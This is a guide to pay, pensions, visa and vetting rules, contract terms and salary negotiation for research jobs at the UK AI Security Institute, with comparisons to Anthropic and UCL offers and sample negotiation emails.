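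The department can approve a civil servant's move to an outside job, impose a waiting period or restrict what they do there, for example by banning them from lobbying the government. University jobs raise fewer concerns but are not automatically exempt. Lab contracts can also limit later work through non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival for a set period.

### A full comparison

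This example compares a Level 5 offer of £110,000 with the minimum salaries for Anthropic's alignment post and the UCL lectureship. It uses 2026/27 tax rates for England and 2025/26 alpha contributions, and assumes no student loan or other income. Figures are rounded to the nearest £10.

| Yearly amount | AISI Level 5 | Anthropic | UCL lecturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross cash | £110,000 | £260,000 | £68,280 |
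| Employee pension contribution | £4,530 | Not published, assumed zero | £4,170 |
| Income tax | £30,710 | £103,200 | £13,080 |
| National Insurance | £4,210 | £7,210 | £3,380 |
| **Take-home pay** | **£70,550** | **£149,590** | **£47,660** |
| Pension earned, per year of retirement | £1,430 | Not published | £910, plus a one-off £2,730 |
| Shares and bonus | None advertised | Shares likely, value unknown | None advertised |

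The UCL column is based on a lecturer who joins the Universities Superannuation Scheme, the usual pension for academics at older universities. Members contribute 6.1% of salary. For each year of work, they earn a pension of one seventy-fifth of salary, plus a lump sum of three times that pension.

The AISI researcher takes home about £22,900 a year more than the lecturer and earns a larger yearly pension. The Anthropic researcher takes home about £79,000 more than the AISI researcher, not counting any shares. The AISI researcher's pension is worth about £18,300 a year, using the tax office's multiple of 16 and subtracting the researcher's own contributions. Adding that to the salary would bring the AISI offer to roughly £128,000 before tax, less than half of Anthropic's lowest salary.

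These results depend on the level offered. A postdoc who joins AISI at Level 3 gets a smaller rise, and an experienced lab engineer could give up far more than £79,000 a year.

### Reasons other than pay

Some people will accept lower pay for the work itself. The AI Security Institute advertises access to several leading models before release, ample computing power, and direct influence on how governments and companies manage advanced AI. It also promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure" and opportunities to publish.

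These are the employer's claims, and some leave room for limits. The opportunity to publish may not extend to research that involves security risks or a company's confidential information. Pre-release access to models depends on the companies' continued cooperation. Applicants who highly value publishing or early access could ask the hiring team what it has published recently and which models it tested before release.

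AISI offers direct employees at least 25 days' holiday, eight public holidays and five days a year for learning, though secondees may get different terms. King's College London gives its researchers at least 10 days for professional development. AISI offers hybrid working without specifying office days. OpenAI expects its London researchers in the office three days a week, and Anthropic asks for at least a quarter of working time in the office.

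## Negotiating level, pay and terms

The level is usually the most valuable thing to negotiate in an AISI offer, because the midpoints of neighbouring levels are up to £20,000 apart, while the range within a level is only £10,000. Base salary is close to fixed. Visa sponsorship and contract length can depend on how AISI recruits for the post, so it's best to check both before applying.

First-hand accounts of AISI offers are hard to find, and there is little public evidence of how often candidates negotiate better ones. Published rules and adverts show which requests AISI could grant, but not how willing it is to do so.

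### Before applying: nationality, visas and vetting

AISI recruits through its own *Current openings* page, which lists vacancies and general expressions of interest, and through the standard civil service recruitment process. General job sites often repost the civil service adverts. Conditions can differ between the two channels even when the work is similar.

On its careers page, the AI Security Institute says it can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. But in its 2026 Workstream Lead advert, it applied the standard nationality rules and ruled out sponsorship, because DSIT could use its sponsorship licence only for certain roles. The April research scientist advert had the same conditions. Anyone who needs a visa should go by the advert for the role, and email the recruitment contact if it is unclear.

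The standard rules come from a general ban on employing "aliens" in the civil service. The UK government's *Civil Service Nationality Rules* trace this ban mainly to a 1955 Act. British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens are not aliens under the Act, though Commonwealth citizens still need the right to work in the UK. European citizens with settled or pre-settled status also qualify for civil service jobs, but Americans on work visas usually don't.

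Indefinite leave to remain, the UK's permanent residence status, may not be enough for every AISI role. AISI's careers page lists it as enough for non-technical roles, but under the Workstream Lead advert it counts only for people who were eligible for the EU settlement scheme by the end of 2020.

AISI can sometimes make exceptions to the standard rules. Its June 2026 *Chief Research Officer* advert offered applicants of other nationalities an "alternative appointment route", subject to approval, and warned that this could delay the start date.

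Every recruit also needs a criminal record check and basic security clearance, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check. Workstream leads need the higher Security Check and must keep it to stay in the job. The Counter Terrorist Check and Security Check usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting, the highest of the three, usually requires ten. A researcher moving from abroad could therefore get a visa but still be unable to take some posts.

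### Permanent and temporary posts

Posts that AISI fills without open competition are usually temporary, and some are senior. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments of 24 months, including a head of alignment and a senior research scientist. AISI's adverts don't always make the contract length clear. In Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* listing, AISI asked for people who could stay at least 24 months, which could mean a fixed term or only a preference.

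Under the Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018), a department needs the Commission's approval to extend a temporary appointment beyond two years. It can make temporary staff permanent only at the most junior grades, all below HEO, so a researcher would normally have to win an open competition to stay. Former civil servants can return within five years without competing again, at the same grade or lower, but only if they first joined through open competition rather than by exception.

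### During interviews: finding out the level

For its misuse red team, the AI Security Institute lists an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. The screening call is a good time to ask the talent partner two questions:

- Which level are you considering me for?
- What evidence would you need to see for the next level up?

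The answers show what to emphasise in the later interviews. AISI sets pay by the scope of the role and the candidate's relevant experience, so the best arguments are that the role has a wider scope than the proposed level suggests, or that the candidate has already done work of that scope.

A job title does not fix the level, so applicants have room to discuss it. The AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead Safeguards* (2025) advert put the post at "Level 5 Low", whereas the 2026 Workstream Lead post is at Level 6. The duties and selection criteria are very similar, so a candidate offered a workstream lead post at Level 5 could reasonably ask how it differs from a Level 6 post. "Low" suggests that AISI sometimes decides where in a level's range a post belongs before meeting candidates.

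The advert limits what a department can offer. Departments must publish the total pay available, and can't appoint someone on terms materially different from those advertised, including different duties. They need the Civil Service Commission's approval to pay more than 20% above the advertised salary. The Commission considers whether advertising the higher salary would have attracted a wider and better field of applicants. Moving up a level is therefore easier when the advert covers several, as the April research scientist advert did with Levels 4 to 6.

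Interviewers may ask about salary expectations. Imperial College London's *Negotiating a job offer* page advises researchers to prepare a figure based on similar jobs, but to wait for an offer before negotiating.

### At the offer: what is fixed and what can move

DSIT says new entrants are "expected" to start at the minimum of the pay band. That wording may leave a little room to negotiate, but DSIT's adverts don't mention any exceptions. Elsewhere in government, the Home Office says that external candidates for posts with its digital allowance "will always start" at the minimum, while Ofgem's *Pay and benefits* page allows a higher start for exceptional skills, knowledge or experience.

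In a technical post, a higher base salary might just mean a smaller allowance, as it did in AISI's 2026 adverts. The rule matters more in posts without the allowance, such as AISI's *AI Risk Analysis Lead*, which had a range of £58,040–£64,995. A new entrant should have planned on £58,040.

These terms are more promising:

| Term | Published position | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Place within the level | A £10,000 range at Levels 3 to 6, and one figure at Level 7 | A figure in the upper half, with evidence of experience |
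| Start date | Depends on pre-employment checks and any vetting | A date that allows for both the checks and your notice period |
| Office days | DSIT's norm is 40–60% of working time, but some AISI posts require three days a week | An agreed pattern, confirmed in writing |
| Location | Some posts can be in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh or Salford | Confirmation that total pay would be the same as in London |
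| Secondment | AISI supports some | Terms agreed by both employers |

The pension contribution rate and holiday allowance are standard, so there is little point in negotiating them. Holiday rises by one day a year to a maximum of 30.

### Secondments and serving civil servants

A researcher on secondment works at AISI but stays employed by a university or company, which may suit someone who wants to keep a permanent academic post. Secondments from outside the civil service can last up to two years, or longer with the Civil Service Commission's approval. AISI warns that secondees may get different benefits, so the agreement should state who pays the salary, which pension continues and who approves leave.

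Serving civil servants can join on loan from their own department. The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants for its April research scientist posts to get their department's agreement before applying. The two departments and the civil servant then agree the terms of the loan, including the grade on return. Someone who takes on more senior work at AISI could try to negotiate a higher grade on return.

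The band-minimum rule applies to new entrants, so a serving civil servant may be able to keep a higher base salary on transfer. For example, a Grade 7 on £66,000 might move to AISI at Level 5 for a total of £105,000. If AISI keeps that total the same, the allowance would be £39,000 instead of a new entrant's £43,380. The person would get no extra pay, but each year of service would add about £100 more to their annual pension than to a new entrant's.

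Promotion can also raise the base salary, but AISI hasn't published its rules for technical staff. In the Senior Civil Service, staff get no rise for moving to another job at the same grade. On promotion, they get at most a 10% rise or the minimum of the new grade, whichever is higher. A Grade 6 on £74,605 who became a deputy director would normally start at £86,000, because a 10% rise would take them only to about £82,070. A Level 6 or 7 researcher promoted this way could take a large pay cut if their technical allowance stopped.

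### Pay above the usual range

AISI has shown some flexibility for senior researchers. In August 2025, the AI Security Institute said that it would consider paying a Research Director more than the usual £105,000–£145,000. It did not give an upper limit, but government pay controls affect how high it can go without outside approval:

| Type of post | Cabinet Office or Civil Service Chief Operating Officer must approve | Treasury minister must approve |
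|---|---|---|
| Deputy director | Above £117,800 | Above £174,000 |
| Director | Above £162,500 | Above £174,000 |
| Director general | Above £174,000 | Above £208,100 |
| Specialist outside the Senior Civil Service | No equivalent limit | Above £174,000 |

The last row applies to most AISI researchers. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) covers all civil service appointments and counts allowances towards the £174,000. AISI could therefore pay a specialist up to £29,000 more than the Level 7 package before it needed the minister's approval, though the department may have its own lower limits.

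The threshold was £150,000 until July 2025 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). Level 7's £145,000 is just below the old limit, which may be why AISI's scale stops there.

A department needs approval before it advertises or commits to a salary above the £174,000 threshold. The Treasury can fine a department up to five times the pay package for breaking the rules, so an informal promise of a salary above the threshold is unreliable until the approval arrives. The minister can also approve a higher figure for an exceptional candidate, but the department must keep it out of the advert, so the advertised maximum for a very senior post may not be the real one.

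AISI does offer such salaries. In June 2026 it advertised for a Chief Research Officer at £230,000–£240,000, well above the top of the director general range. AISI's Director, an equal co-leader, could get at most £162,500. At least at the most senior level, the government is evidently willing to pay far more for technical leadership than for general management.

A candidate can't negotiate a pivotal role allowance, because new recruits aren't eligible. Existing senior civil servants can receive one, but their department must review it every six months and can normally spend no more than 0.5% of its Senior Civil Service pay bill on all such allowances.

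### An example: from Level 4 to Level 5

Suppose AISI offers a postdoctoral researcher £90,000 at Level 4, after an advert covering Levels 4 to 6. The researcher thinks Level 5 is a better match. On the August 2026 pay table, the options are:

| | Current offer | Top of Level 4 | Bottom of Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total package | £90,000 | £95,000 | £105,000 |
| Base salary | £47,355 | £47,355 | £61,620 |
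| Technical allowance | £42,645 | £47,645 | £43,380 |
| Yearly pension earned per year of service | £1,100 | £1,100 | £1,430 |

Level 5 would pay £15,000 more, of which £14,265 would be pensionable base salary. Moving to the top of Level 4 would add £5,000, all of it as an allowance.

AISI doesn't publish separate criteria for Levels 4 and 5, so applicants have to infer them from its job adverts. Evidence for a higher level might include choosing a project's research question, leading other people's work, supervising a student or building software that other teams use. A long publication list is weaker evidence if someone else directed the research.

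The researcher could write to the talent partner:

> Thank you for the offer. I'd very much like to join the team, but could Level 5 be a better fit? In my current job I designed our last evaluation project, led two engineers on it and supervised a PhD student. I understand I'd do similar work at AISI. How did my interviews compare with what you expect at Level 5, and would you consider me at that level on £105,000?

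If AISI refuses, the researcher could make a smaller request:

> I understand. Could you offer £95,000 at Level 4? I'd also like to know what I'd need to show to reach Level 5, and when you would next review my level.

An AI company's offer shows that the researcher's skills are in demand, but AISI is unlikely to match a salary of £260,000. Evidence about the size of the job is more useful. Rejecting AISI's offer as a negotiating tactic is risky, because if the best candidate in an open competition turns a job down, the department must offer it to the next suitable candidate or close the competition.

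Moving to Level 5 could add an approval step if the post is temporary. Departments need the Civil Service Commission's approval to appoint anyone without open competition at or above the minimum salary for a director, according to the Commission's *Exceptions* page. That minimum is now £105,000, which is also the bottom of Level 5. The Commission has given AISI advance approval for some technical posts, so the talent partner should be able to say whether it covers this one.

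### What to get in writing

Before accepting, ask for written answers to these questions:

- Is the technical allowance contractual, and can AISI reduce or withdraw it?
- When will AISI review my pay, and would a rise in base salary reduce the allowance?
- Is the post permanent? If it isn't, when does it end and can AISI extend it?
- How much notice must each side give?
- Which security clearance do I need, and can I start before it comes through?

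The most serious mistake is to resign from a current job too early. A provisional offer still depends on the required checks, and a delay or refusal could leave someone without work. It's safer to wait until AISI confirms in writing that the checks are complete and gives a start date.

An offer may be for a different job from the one advertised. DSIT can keep successful candidates on a reserve list for 12 months and offer them similar roles, including some at a lower grade. People who narrowly miss the standard may also get a lower-grade offer. It is worth checking the level and base salary again before accepting.

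Applicants should also save a copy of the advert, because DSIT removes it when applications close. The copy may be their only record of the advertised pay, duties and conditions if the offer differs.
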